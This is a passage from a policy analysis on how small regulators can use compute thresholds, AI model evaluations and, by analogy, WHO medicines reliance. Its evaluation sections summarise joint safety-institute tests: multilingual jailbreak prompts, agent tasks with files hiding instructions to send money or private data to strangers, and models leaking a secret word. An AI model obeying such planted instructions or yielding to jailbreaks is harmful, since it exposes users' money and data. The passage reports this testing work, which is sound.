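Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer would have a full set of duties in the EU but none in South Korea, because this is well above the EU's threshold but only about a third of the Californian and South Korean ones.

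Local development uses far less compute. If a hospital group adapted an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters using a billion tokens of medical notes, the training would take about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The EU's threshold is about 24,000 times higher. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Actual use might reach 40 percent of that speed, so one server with eight A100s would complete the hospital group's training in about five days. Training the 400-billion-parameter model would take 20,000 of the same chips more than five months.

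Almost all local development therefore falls below a compute threshold, and the eight-person lending company in Nairobi would not have to file anything. This largely addresses the Kenyan senators' fear that AI rules would drive young companies out of the market.

The definition of "cumulative" computation still matters. South Korea's draft notice counts all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but lets companies leave out computation that didn't materially improve performance. A company whose "substantial modification" brings a model into scope takes on all the duties. BSA objects that this company may know the least about how the model was built, while the original developer, just under the threshold, has no duties. The objection is fair, but the case should be rare. The hospital's fine-tuning adds about 0.0004 percent of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could only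 push a model over the threshold if the model was already almost exactly there. A large company that put another 10²⁵ FLOP into somebody else's model might well push it over.

Copying the rule carelessly would cause much more trouble. If a law covered anyone who offers a model with cumulative training compute above 10²⁶, it would cover the hospital once it adapted an open-weight model that had taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ to train, because the original compute counts toward the adapted model's total. The Korean draft seems to avoid this by binding the original developer and those who bring a model into scope. Other countries could state explicitly that a company adapting a model counts only the compute it adds.

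### How a ministry abroad would learn the number

According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, South Korea's draft guidelines from September 2025 offer three ways to measure cumulative compute: a theoretical estimate, an empirical or statistical one, and hardware logs. The logs are the best evidence, but they are in the data centre where the model was trained, so a ministry with no such data centre in its territory has none to inspect. Heim and Koessler's suggestion of checking with cloud companies assumes that the regulator can question them, which such a ministry probably cannot do.

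A regulator could ask the developer for a model's training compute, which the developer knows and could report in one line. South Korea can put some pressure behind such a request because large foreign companies with no office there must appoint a domestic representative. According to the International Trade Administration, this requirement applies to companies with total annual revenue of a trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of ten billion won, or a million daily users in the country. A country with a small market has less leverage over a company that doesn't answer, and its ministry can't verify any figure it receives.

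If a form asks for "training compute" without defining it, developers can honestly report different figures for the same model. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard method of measurement, and they recommend counting only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. A recital in the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If a developer spends 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ on later stages, it could declare 8.5 × 10²⁵ under the first method or 1.05 × 10²⁶ under the second, and only the second figure crosses the Korean threshold.

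Outsiders can estimate training compute without anyone's cooperation. The research group Epoch AI publishes such estimates, and estimates of this kind put Mistral and Cohere below the frontier. But outsiders often have to guess both the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). If the evidence suggests between 300 billion and one trillion parameters, and between 10 and 30 trillion tokens, the estimate ranges from 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That whole range is above the EU's threshold, but South Korea's threshold falls within it.

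An official can also miscalculate training compute from accurate figures. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these N should be the number of active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens. An official who used the full trillion would get 1.2 × 10²⁶ and send a legal notice to a company whose model is below every threshold. A ministry would do better to use an estimate above the threshold as grounds to presume that the model is covered, and let the company rebut this with its records, which gives the company a reason to reveal the actual figure.

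The third option is to adopt another authority's list. A regulation could cover any model that the European Commission lists as posing systemic risk. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish this list and keep it up to date, so the ministry could consult it without having to estimate anything itself. A developer would also have little basis for contesting a classification it had already accepted in Europe.

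This would probably suit a small ministry best, but it has serious gaps. The list covers the European market, so it could leave out a model that a Chinese developer offers in East Africa but not in Europe. It also gives little beyond names, because the technical files go to the EU's AI Office. The other authority can also revoke its rules. In October 2023, a US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and a country that had tied its own rule to those reports would have lost its trigger immediately. In some countries, letting a foreign body change the scope of domestic law may also raise a constitutional objection. The minister could avoid this by adopting each update in a short notice, though that would cause some delay. The minister should also have the power to add a model by name, and outside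 estimates would be useful evidence for that.

### Capable models below the line

Compute thresholds rest on the assumption that models below them are less capable than models above them. Better training methods weaken this assumption every year, though nobody knows exactly how fast. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the pace. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues put it at about threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate, based on the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given capability level. California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so a capability that first requires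 compute at California's threshold could be reached at the EU's once the compute needed has fallen tenfold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 times | 25 months |
| Amodei | 4 times | 20 months |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 7 to 10 months |

MIRI's figure depends partly on weights its analyst chose by judgement, and it may well be too high. But it measures what a regulator needs to know, which is how soon others can reproduce a covered model's capabilities with little compute. Even on the slower estimates, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would fall below the EU's threshold in a little over two years.

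For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, slightly less than doubling every year. The compute budget was 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold, and Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models. Still, a FLOP count does not measure data quality, so two models with the same count can differ greatly in capability.

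Distillation, the training of a small model on a large one's output, is even harder for a threshold to catch. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates two trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a 30-billion-parameter model. Training the small model takes 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even counting synthetic data generation, as the recital recommends, the total is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold. The small model won't match the large one in everything, but it may come close in the skills the training text covers. A rule could catch the small model by also counting the compute used to train the large one, but it would then cover many small models.

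The third weakness is the compute that developers now use after pretraining, especially for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. Heim and Koessler knew that improvements made after pretraining could be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in pretraining compute. They left these improvements out of the count partly because the fine-tuning they knew of usually took about 1 percent of the pretraining compute, and 14 percent in the largest case apart from one small robotics model. That was reasonable in 2024 but is much less so now. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026), but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities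 Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

Counting later training, as the EU and South Korea do, is therefore better than counting pretraining alone. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because 6ND leaves out the computation used in millions of practice attempts, and developers rarely publish how many they ran. No training total includes the computation used when a company lets a finished model work longer on each problem.

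### How quickly a fixed number ages

Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to shift gradually, but figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 give some reason to doubt that. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models and proposed it as a shared measure for safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Two straight lines fit the points. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

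If a ministry reviews its threshold every three years, the loss would fall by 0.066 between reviews at the old rate and by 0.47 at the new one. A fall of 0.47 would have taken 21 years at the old rate. Nine months of data is too little to establish that the new rate will last, but a ministry that planned its reviews in 2025 would have had no warning of the change.

Observers disagree about what caused the bend. gw (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the bend is a measurement artefact. The blogger doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small. The post also quotes a METR employee,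 speaking personally, who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

These explanations matter differently for a threshold. If OpenAI mainly used more compute, the new models exceeded the threshold by a wider margin and it worked. If OpenAI mainly used compute better, other developers may soon get similar results while staying below the threshold. The loss figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. gw's account is plausible and the least alarming, but it still implies two years of progress within months, and a fixed review schedule would be poorly suited to that pace.

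Loss would be a poor replacement for compute in a small country's law. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki, and stresses that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning. Loss also depends on the test data and on how each model divides text into tokens, so figures from two companies may not be comparable. Only the developer can measure the loss of an unreleased base model, whereas a regulator can at least estimate compute from outside.

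Somebody would therefore have to keep the compute threshold current. In the EU, the Commission can amend it without a new act of parliament, and South Korea's government can do the same because its threshold is set by decree. The South Korean government approved a revision of the decree in July, covering matters such as public procurement and support for startups, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). BSA still gave the threshold as 10²⁶ in August. Both governments have specialists to advise on a new number. In a small ministry, the job might fall to a lawyer who also handles telecoms licences, and who would first have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold.

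Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower a compute threshold over time and to raise it. To keep covering models with a given capability, regulators must lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP should drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. To cover only the leading models, regulators must raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. Heim and Koessler put that growth at about fourfold a year, which would raise the same threshold to 1.6 × 10²⁶ over the same period, more than 140 times the lower figure. A ministry that can read ten files a year has to choose the higher threshold and accept that some dangerous models will fall below it. It could also write the EU's threshold into its regulation by reference, so that the figure changes whenever the Commission changes it.

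### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would agree with much of this criticism. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they defend the threshold only as an "initial filter". Crossing it should bring a model to the regulator's attention and require the developer to study the risks. Evaluations should then determine which safeguards the model needs. They argue that risk estimates and capability tests are better measures, but too slow and difficult to use as a first filter. They also suggest combining compute with other measures, such as the number of users, to catch models that are widely used but not very large.

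Compute thresholds are still defensible as a way to identify companies. A developer that uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model has a great deal of money and almost certainly has a safety team that can respond to a regulator. A small ministry could therefore apply the duties to the developer once any of its models crosses the threshold, which would also bring its smaller and distilled models into scope. This wouldn't cover a different company that distilled the same model or trained a rival model more efficiently.

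The defence is weaker when a threshold is used to clear models. A model can fall below the threshold without being tested, and one below it in 2026 may be more capable than one above it in 2024. Some of the advantages that Heim and Koessler list also depend on where the regulator is. Being able to measure compute early helps an authority that hears about a training run before it starts, but a ministry abroad usually learns of a model on the day of its release.

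A compute threshold is a first filter, so regulators also need staff who can assess the models it identifies. In Brussels, officials can follow up a notification with questions and understand the answers. If a ministry has no such staff, its threshold will produce a list of large models but won't lead to decisions about them.

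## Evaluation requirements and the joint tests of national AI institutes

A ministry can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, but examining them takes access, computing power and specialist staff, as well as realistic test requests and a rule for marking the answers. To test whether a new model would help a swindler empty people's mobile-money accounts, officials should write the requests in the languages that swindlers use. Ideally they would test a version without safeguards, because a refusal hides what the model could do for someone who gets past the safeguards. They should also decide in advance whether a model fails if it refuses at first and then drafts half of the fraudulent message.

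Many governments could afford to run a very large set of AI tests once, but a permanent team costs far more. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, gives the costs of Stanford's HELM, an academic exercise that tested 30 models in 42 scenarios. Access to the closed models cost $38,001, and the open ones took about 19,500 hours of computing on AI chips. By Dias's figures, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received about $65 million in 2025 and its Canadian counterpart $36.5 million, while the initial allocations for AI trust and safety in Brazil and India were about $7 million and $2 million. These budgets don't cover exactly the same things, but the British figure is about nine times Brazil's and more than thirty times India's.

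Kenya also has an AI safety institute. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate but no dedicated computing on the public record. A data protection office that took on AI alongside its other work would probably start with fewer resources.

### A duty to evaluate, without a test

Many governments want AI models to be tested, but few have made testing a legal duty. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating models or verifying claims about them, spread over sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the model's developer. One is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them adversarially, by trying to make them misbehave. The other is Article 30 of South Korea's Framework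 Act, but its status is unclear because Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on a developer.

Ninety of the 136 provisions name self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party; some do both. Self-assessment has advantages, since the developer knows the model best and already has the version without safeguards. But the developer also chooses the tests and profits from a good result. An independent body could correct for this if it had the power to act. Of the eleven jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues credit with an evaluation body, only the EU has one with that power. Their count omits Kenya's institute.

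If a country's law says only that a provider "must evaluate" a general-purpose model before offering it to the public, a provider could comply by running a hundred English questions once and filing a two-page summary. Officials who later learned that the model gives instructions in Kiswahili for SIM-card fraud would have no breach to cite. If the ministry blocked the model anyway, the provider could argue in court that officials had invented the standard afterwards. Even a careful provider couldn't tell from the law how much testing is enough.

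Tests go out of date too quickly to be written into the Act, so the Act could let the minister name them in regulations. It could also require each provider to report the version it tested, the languages, the number of attempts and who marked the answers. Providers should also have to state in advance which result would stop them from releasing the model. A ministry without the expertise to set a pass mark could then at least hold providers to the ones they set themselves.

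A government can also set conditions as a customer. Schwab and colleagues describe Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI, which makes suppliers complete check sheets and requires verification before release and again after a major model update. The ministry needs no authority over the developer because it can refuse to buy. But the guideline protects only the government's own systems.

### Three joint tests

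Institutes can share testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has published three joint tests, and Adan and colleagues found none later than July 2025.

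In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. According to NIST, the American standards agency, they used two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, partly to learn how to make such platforms work together. On a test in 14 languages, the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. Adan and colleagues found no record of an African role in that analysis.

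#### The language test

The next exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards still work in languages other than English. Singapore led it, with Japan as co-lead, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. A full set for one language had 699 prompts, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the models, a third model marked the answers, and speakers of each language then checked the marks. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm.

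The human markers accepted an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in other languages stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of those in English. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one of them gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts. The two models also differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories in Kiswahili, so a Kenyan bank choosing between them would need Kiswahili results for each.

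Kenya's institute wrote the chapter on Kiswahili. Some answers mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the question or answered a different one. When asked for illegal instructions, a model gave some of the steps before explaining that they were illegal. In another case, a model said it wouldn't reveal a secret word, then revealed it. The chapter gives examples but no counts, so a regulator can't tell how common these failures were. South Korea's institute counted 127 cases in which a jailbreak worked in Korean or English but not both. In 98 of them, it worked in Korean.

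Japan's results show why a law that sets a pass mark also needs to specify how answers are marked. On 400 prompts, the human markers rejected 81 of one model's answers, while the automated judge rejected 41. If a law had required 85 percent of answers to be acceptable, the model would have passed with 90 percent under the automated judge and failed with 80 percent under the human markers.

For Kiswahili, the automated judge and the Kenyan markers disagreed on no more than 5 percent of answers. Japan's institute noted that the markers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them, so the result is less encouraging than it looks for an office that wants to save on marking. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found 95 percent agreement in Kiswahili, between an automated judge and a single native speaker. The judge rated "they're still learning" and "ni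 utoto tu" ("it is just childishness") as similar in meaning, but the speaker rated them as different because the Kiswahili phrase is harsher.

Markers also need to know local law. One prompt, about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was meant to test for copyright violations. Canada's institute pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016, so the prompt no longer worked as a copyright test in Canada.

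#### The agent test

In July 2025, the network tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on fraud and leaks, in which two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless task led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction to send somebody's money or private data to a stranger. A third group were ordinary requests that a careless agent could handle unsafely, for example by posting a message that contained a password.

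The larger, closed model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one 23 percent. These rates are far below those in the language test, though the models and tasks were different. The failures were not necessarily harmful, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use the tools. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but they showed no consistent pattern across languages. With 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate of 46 percent has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so small differences between languages mean little.

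This time, the organisers kept the automated verdicts separate from the human markers' sheets. Two automated judges disagreed with the humans on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the judges were usually too lenient. In some tasks, an agent began carrying out a malicious request and then paused to ask for clarification. The humans failed it for starting, while some automated judges passed it because it hadn't finished. An office testing agents in Kiswahili should therefore budget for human marking.

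#### What Kenya contributed

In the language test, Kenyan staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. In the agent test, they also translated tasks, helped to analyse the cybersecurity records, and wrote ten new fraud tasks and their accompanying tools, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. Of the institutes that didn't lead part of the exercise, only Kenya's and France's contributed new tasks. Each report has four Kenyan authors.

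Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises. Singapore's institute ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform, and the lead institutes decided how to score them. Adan and colleagues describe this as "extractive collaboration", in which African participants supply labour or data while others control the design and the equipment. They acknowledge that Canada, a rich country, ran no models either, and that the documents don't show whether either country chose its role.

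The label seems too harsh for the language test. Kenya could repeat the test on rented chips, because the organisers published the prompts with Moonshot, which is open-source, and anyone can download the two models. The criticism that Kenya had little say over the scoring is stronger, because the scoring determines what counts as harm. Ten tasks are also too few to show that a model won't help with fraud in Kenya. A model that fails a quarter of such tasks would still pass all ten about one time in eighteen.

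The joint tests are of limited use for decisions about particular models. The institutes wanted to improve testing methods, so they labelled the models only "A" and "B" in the reports. An official in Uganda who wanted to warn hospitals about the model that did worse in Kiswahili couldn't identify it from the report. Kenya's markers may well have known which model it was, since Japan's institute wrote that markers could see each model's identity. Access to that information is a practical benefit of taking part. The models are also well behind today's frontier, so the results are better used as a guide to what to test for.

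### What a small regulator could do, by cost

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from members that the network presented at its 2026 meeting in Seoul. France's institute recommends that evaluators with few resources first ask what decision the work will inform and which results would change it, then run light tests and go deeper only if these find something. A small regulator has roughly four options, from cheapest to most expensive.

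| Option | What it takes | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read developers' reports against a checklist | One trained official for a few days per model | Missing tests, untested languages, too few attempts | False or selective results |
| Run public tests through a paid interface | A programmer, markers and a small budget for access | Weak safeguards, differences between models or versions | What the model can do without safeguards |
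| Test local languages and uses | Native speakers and sector experts for several weeks | Unsafe answers in Kiswahili, errors about local law, help with local frauds | Most dangerous capabilities that don't depend on language |
| Commission an outside evaluator | A large contract and, for closed models, the developer's cooperation | Serious help with cyberattacks or weapons, agents that evade control | Whatever the time and access don't allow |

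For the checklist, an official could start from the network's first guidance document, which the members completed in 2026. It covers how to define the aim of an evaluation, choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and get the best performance out of a model. The network wrote it for outside evaluators, but an official can easily turn its topics into questions. Did the developer test the version it released? What tools did the model have, and how many attempts? Did anyone outside the company check the results? A developer may ignore a letter asking for missing answers, but the official can at least tell hospitals and banks what the report leaves out.

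Running a modest public test through a paid interface costs little and mainly requires people's time. If each question and answer takes 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10 (both invented but reasonable figures), running all 699 prompts of the language test once costs about $7. At three minutes per answer, one person needs about 35 hours to mark them. Many of Dias's interviewees considered the lack of computing a major obstacle in developing countries, which is true for running large open-weight models locally but much less so for a test like this.

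Developers can also train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so an office should keep some of its own prompts private. A paid interface gives access only on the company's terms. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A regulator should get written permission before sending a model thousands of requests about fraud, or the company may close its account halfway through.

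#### Local languages and uses

Local testing is probably the best use of a small budget, because developers are unlikely to do it well. A regulator can also start from existing tests. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, contains 4,216 verified safety tests across African languages, including prompts that mix languages. The organisers selected them from more than 42,000 attacks that 320 participants submitted in an open competition.

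Small groups can also test particular uses. NileAGI, which works on models that can run on affordable local hardware, tested eight small open models on 2,569 Swahili school questions. Model size alone didn't explain the ranking, so an education ministry can't just pick the largest. A regulator without such specialists could borrow them. For the network's language test, the Australian government drew on researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency, according to the Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

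Privacy law may make AI evaluation harder. Dias reports that AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to use expensive cryptographic methods to test AI while complying with the Data Protection Act and other countries' rules on keeping data within their borders, although anonymised data could have given similar protection much more cheaply. Kenya's data protection office could help, without testing any AI itself, by publishing guidance on when evaluators may use anonymised records.

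#### Outside evaluators and their access

A small regulator can't match the teams that test whether frontier models could help with weapons or pose loss-of-control risks. Specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research run such tests before release, under voluntary arrangements with developers. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Charnock and colleagues in which evaluators reported inconsistent access and said they had days rather than weeks for testing. A few days may be enough to run a fixed set of tests, but they are often too few to find out whether better tools or instructions would reveal a hidden capability, so a reassuring result from a short test is weak evidence.

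Hiring one of these organisations wouldn't solve the problem of access, because a ministry's contract with an evaluator doesn't bind the developer, who can refuse to cooperate. The EU's AI Office has hired METR to help assess loss-of-control risks, but the Office also has legal powers over the developers. Companies' access programmes for researchers are no substitute. Adan and colleagues found that these offer credits for a single project or a limited period, after which researchers must apply again, and that none of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish.

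A ministry should settle the terms of access before it pays for an evaluation. Adan and colleagues describe AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, which calls for evaluators to have sufficient access, computing power and time, and the freedom to choose their methods and present their results. A contract could make these conditions, and require the evaluator to disclose how many days it had and any limits the developer imposed. Open-weight models are much easier to evaluate, because an evaluator can download one, remove its safeguards and take as long as it likes. Several countries could also share the fee, or use a foreign institute's results.

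### The Partnership on AI's proposals

Dias sets out five strategies for developing economies: decide what to test for, choose suitable methods, build capacity, set criteria, and cooperate internationally. The brief draws partly on interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Much of its advice is sound. Governments short of money should start with critical uses such as healthcare and finance, adapt free tools such as Inspect and Moonshot, and support independent testers where public agencies lack the staff.

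The brief is less helpful on what to do first. It recommends a national risk assessment, a national list of qualities to test for, training for officials and the public, and investment in computing and data. An office with five employees could spend years on these without testing a model. Dias would draw much of the funding from development banks, investors and a UN Global Fund for AI that is still being set up. The brief's estimate of the chips needed is also a poor guide to the cost of a safety test, because it is based partly on MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast hardware trains and runs models.

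Where testing models is too difficult, Dias suggests checking a company's procedures and the professional expertise of the people doing the work. That may work for a local hospital or lender, whose records an inspector can read. It is much weaker for frontier models, because a developer can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. A small state can also rarely inspect a foreign developer's procedures.

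The brief asks developers to give evaluators access to models and documents, but offers no way to compel them. Dias recognises part of the difficulty. The EU's rules for foreign AI companies brought threats of tariffs, and a country that depends on aid would be less able to withstand such pressure. Dias also suggests that developing countries pool datasets and computing, which they could do without any developer's consent. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, for instance, could write and maintain one set of fraud tests in Kiswahili, and each could run it on the models its banks use.

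## Medicines regulators that rely on the World Health Organization and foreign agencies

Medicines agencies have used each other's test results for decades, because many must decide on drugs they couldn't fully assess alone. A company that wants to sell a drug submits a dossier that can run to thousands of pages. In a full review, chemists examine the manufacturing process and the drug's shelf life, clinicians and statisticians check the trials, and inspectors visit the factory. An agency with a handful of pharmacists can't do all of this for every product.

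A medicines regulator has two quicker options than a full review, and West African agencies use both, according to *Comparison of the review models and regulatory timelines of seven countries*. In an abridged review, the agency examines selected parts of the dossier, such as the evidence that the tablets survive local heat, and uses another authority's assessment for the rest. In a verification, it mainly confirms that the product is the same one the other authority approved. Both are forms of reliance, which means giving weight to another regulator's assessment while keeping responsibility for one's own decision. Under recognition, an agency accepts the other regulator's decision without making its own assessment.

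Reliance can save a great deal of staff time. In a hypothetical agency, five assessors have about 1,100 working days a year between them. If a full review takes 60 of those days and a verification takes six, they could complete 18 full reviews or 183 verifications.

### The four maturity levels

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, grades national medicines agencies with its Global Benchmarking Tool. Assessors examine how well an agency registers products, licenses companies, inspects factories, tests samples, polices the market and tracks side effects. An algorithm converts the scores into a maturity level from 1 to 4. WHO estimates of these levels from April 2022 covered all 194 member states, though many relied on older assessments.

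| Level | Meaning | Countries, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system | 98 |
| 2 | An evolving system | 40 |
| 3 | A stable, well-functioning and integrated system | 56, including level 4 |
| 4 | An advanced system that keeps improving | Counted with level 3 |

The newest figures cover only the upper levels. By December 2025, 62 member states had reached level 3 or held a full or transitional WHO listing as a reference authority, according to the WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). The other 132 were at lower levels or had no confirmed grade. The 62 included 19 countries that the WHO had benchmarked at level 3 or 4. The WHO (2026) announced in April that Kazakhstan had reached level 3, and Mozambique followed in August, according to WebWire's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*.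 That makes 21 countries benchmarked at level 3 or 4, if none has lost its status and no others have joined.

### One tablet, from the WHO to Malawi

Suppose an Indian company wants to sell its generic HIV tablet in Malawi. It first applies for prequalification, the WHO's assessment of a product's quality, safety and efficacy. The WHO began prequalifying vaccines in 1987 to guide purchases by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and added medicines in 2001 in response to HIV.

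The company sends the WHO its dossier, including evidence that the body absorbs the generic much as it does the original drug. Assessors review the dossier, and inspectors check the factory. Many of the assessors come from national agencies, including those of Botswana, Kenya and Zambia. The WHO allows itself 270 days for a full assessment of a medicine and gives the company 450 days to answer questions, for a total of 720 days. In 2025, 86 percent of the medicines it prequalified after a full assessment met that limit.

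Even after prequalification, the company must register its product with Malawi's national agency before selling it there. It can ask the agency to use the collaborative registration procedure, which the WHO introduced in 2013. The WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* sets out the steps. The company gives the agency the same dossier that it gave the WHO, updated for any changes the WHO has approved, and declares any differences. It also pays the normal national fee and signs a separate consent form for each country, which allows the WHO to share its evaluation.

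If Malawi's agency agrees to use the procedure for this tablet, the WHO gives named officials access to a secure website once they have each signed a confidentiality undertaking. There they can read the WHO's reports on the dossier and the factory inspections, along with its laboratory results. They can learn from a full report why the assessors were worried about an impurity and what the company did to satisfy them, whereas a public summary might show only that the impurity was within limits.

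Malawi's officials still have two main jobs. The first is to confirm that the tablet is the same one in all essential features. A company may make a drug at two factories, only one of which the WHO has inspected, or offer a cheaper version with a different coating. *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* explains that small administrative differences are acceptable, such as label changes to meet local rules.

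The officials must also decide whether the tablet suits Malawi. They might ask whether it lasts in a clinic without air conditioning, whether patients can read the leaflet, and whether health workers can run the blood tests the drug requires. A WHO assessor in Geneva cannot easily answer these questions.

The agency commits to deciding within 90 days of gaining access to the reports, and to informing the WHO and the company within a further 30 days. It can refuse to register the tablet. After registration, the company must tell the agency about changes to the product within 30 calendar days of the WHO approving them, according to WHO guidance (2018).

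#### When the assessment comes from a foreign regulator

A second version of the procedure uses assessments by national or regional regulators. *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (Roldão Santos, 2025) lists eight participating regulators, including the European Medicines Agency and the British, Swiss and Australian regulators. They provide unredacted reports. The company also fills in a summary of the drug's composition and manufacture, the foreign regulator validates it, and the national agency compares it with the local application. The national agency has 90 working days to decide on the application and 30 for later changes.

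According to the WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification*, the foreign regulator authenticates the data and, if it has agreed to, explains its decisions. It doesn't advise Malawi on whether to approve the drug.

Any stringent regulator that can share its reports may take part, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) isn't among the eight that do. Public information is a poor substitute for those reports. *A Road Map for Strengthening and Diversifying Regulatory Pathways in Africa* (Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo, 2026) cites a 2021 Pan American Health Organization study, which found that the information the FDA and Health Canada published about generics left out details such as a product's full composition and the addresses of its factories. Without those details, an agency can't be sure that the drug in the application is the one the FDA approved.

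### Approval times

The fastest well-documented case is lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection. The European Medicines Agency assessed it under a procedure for medicines intended for use outside the EU, with experts from the WHO and some of the target countries taking part. Zambia then approved it on 4 November 2025, after 12 working days, and Zimbabwe after 18. Botswana, Malawi, Rwanda and Tanzania had also approved it by the end of the year. Roldão Santos lists 11 countries using the procedure for lenacapavir, so five had yet to approve it.

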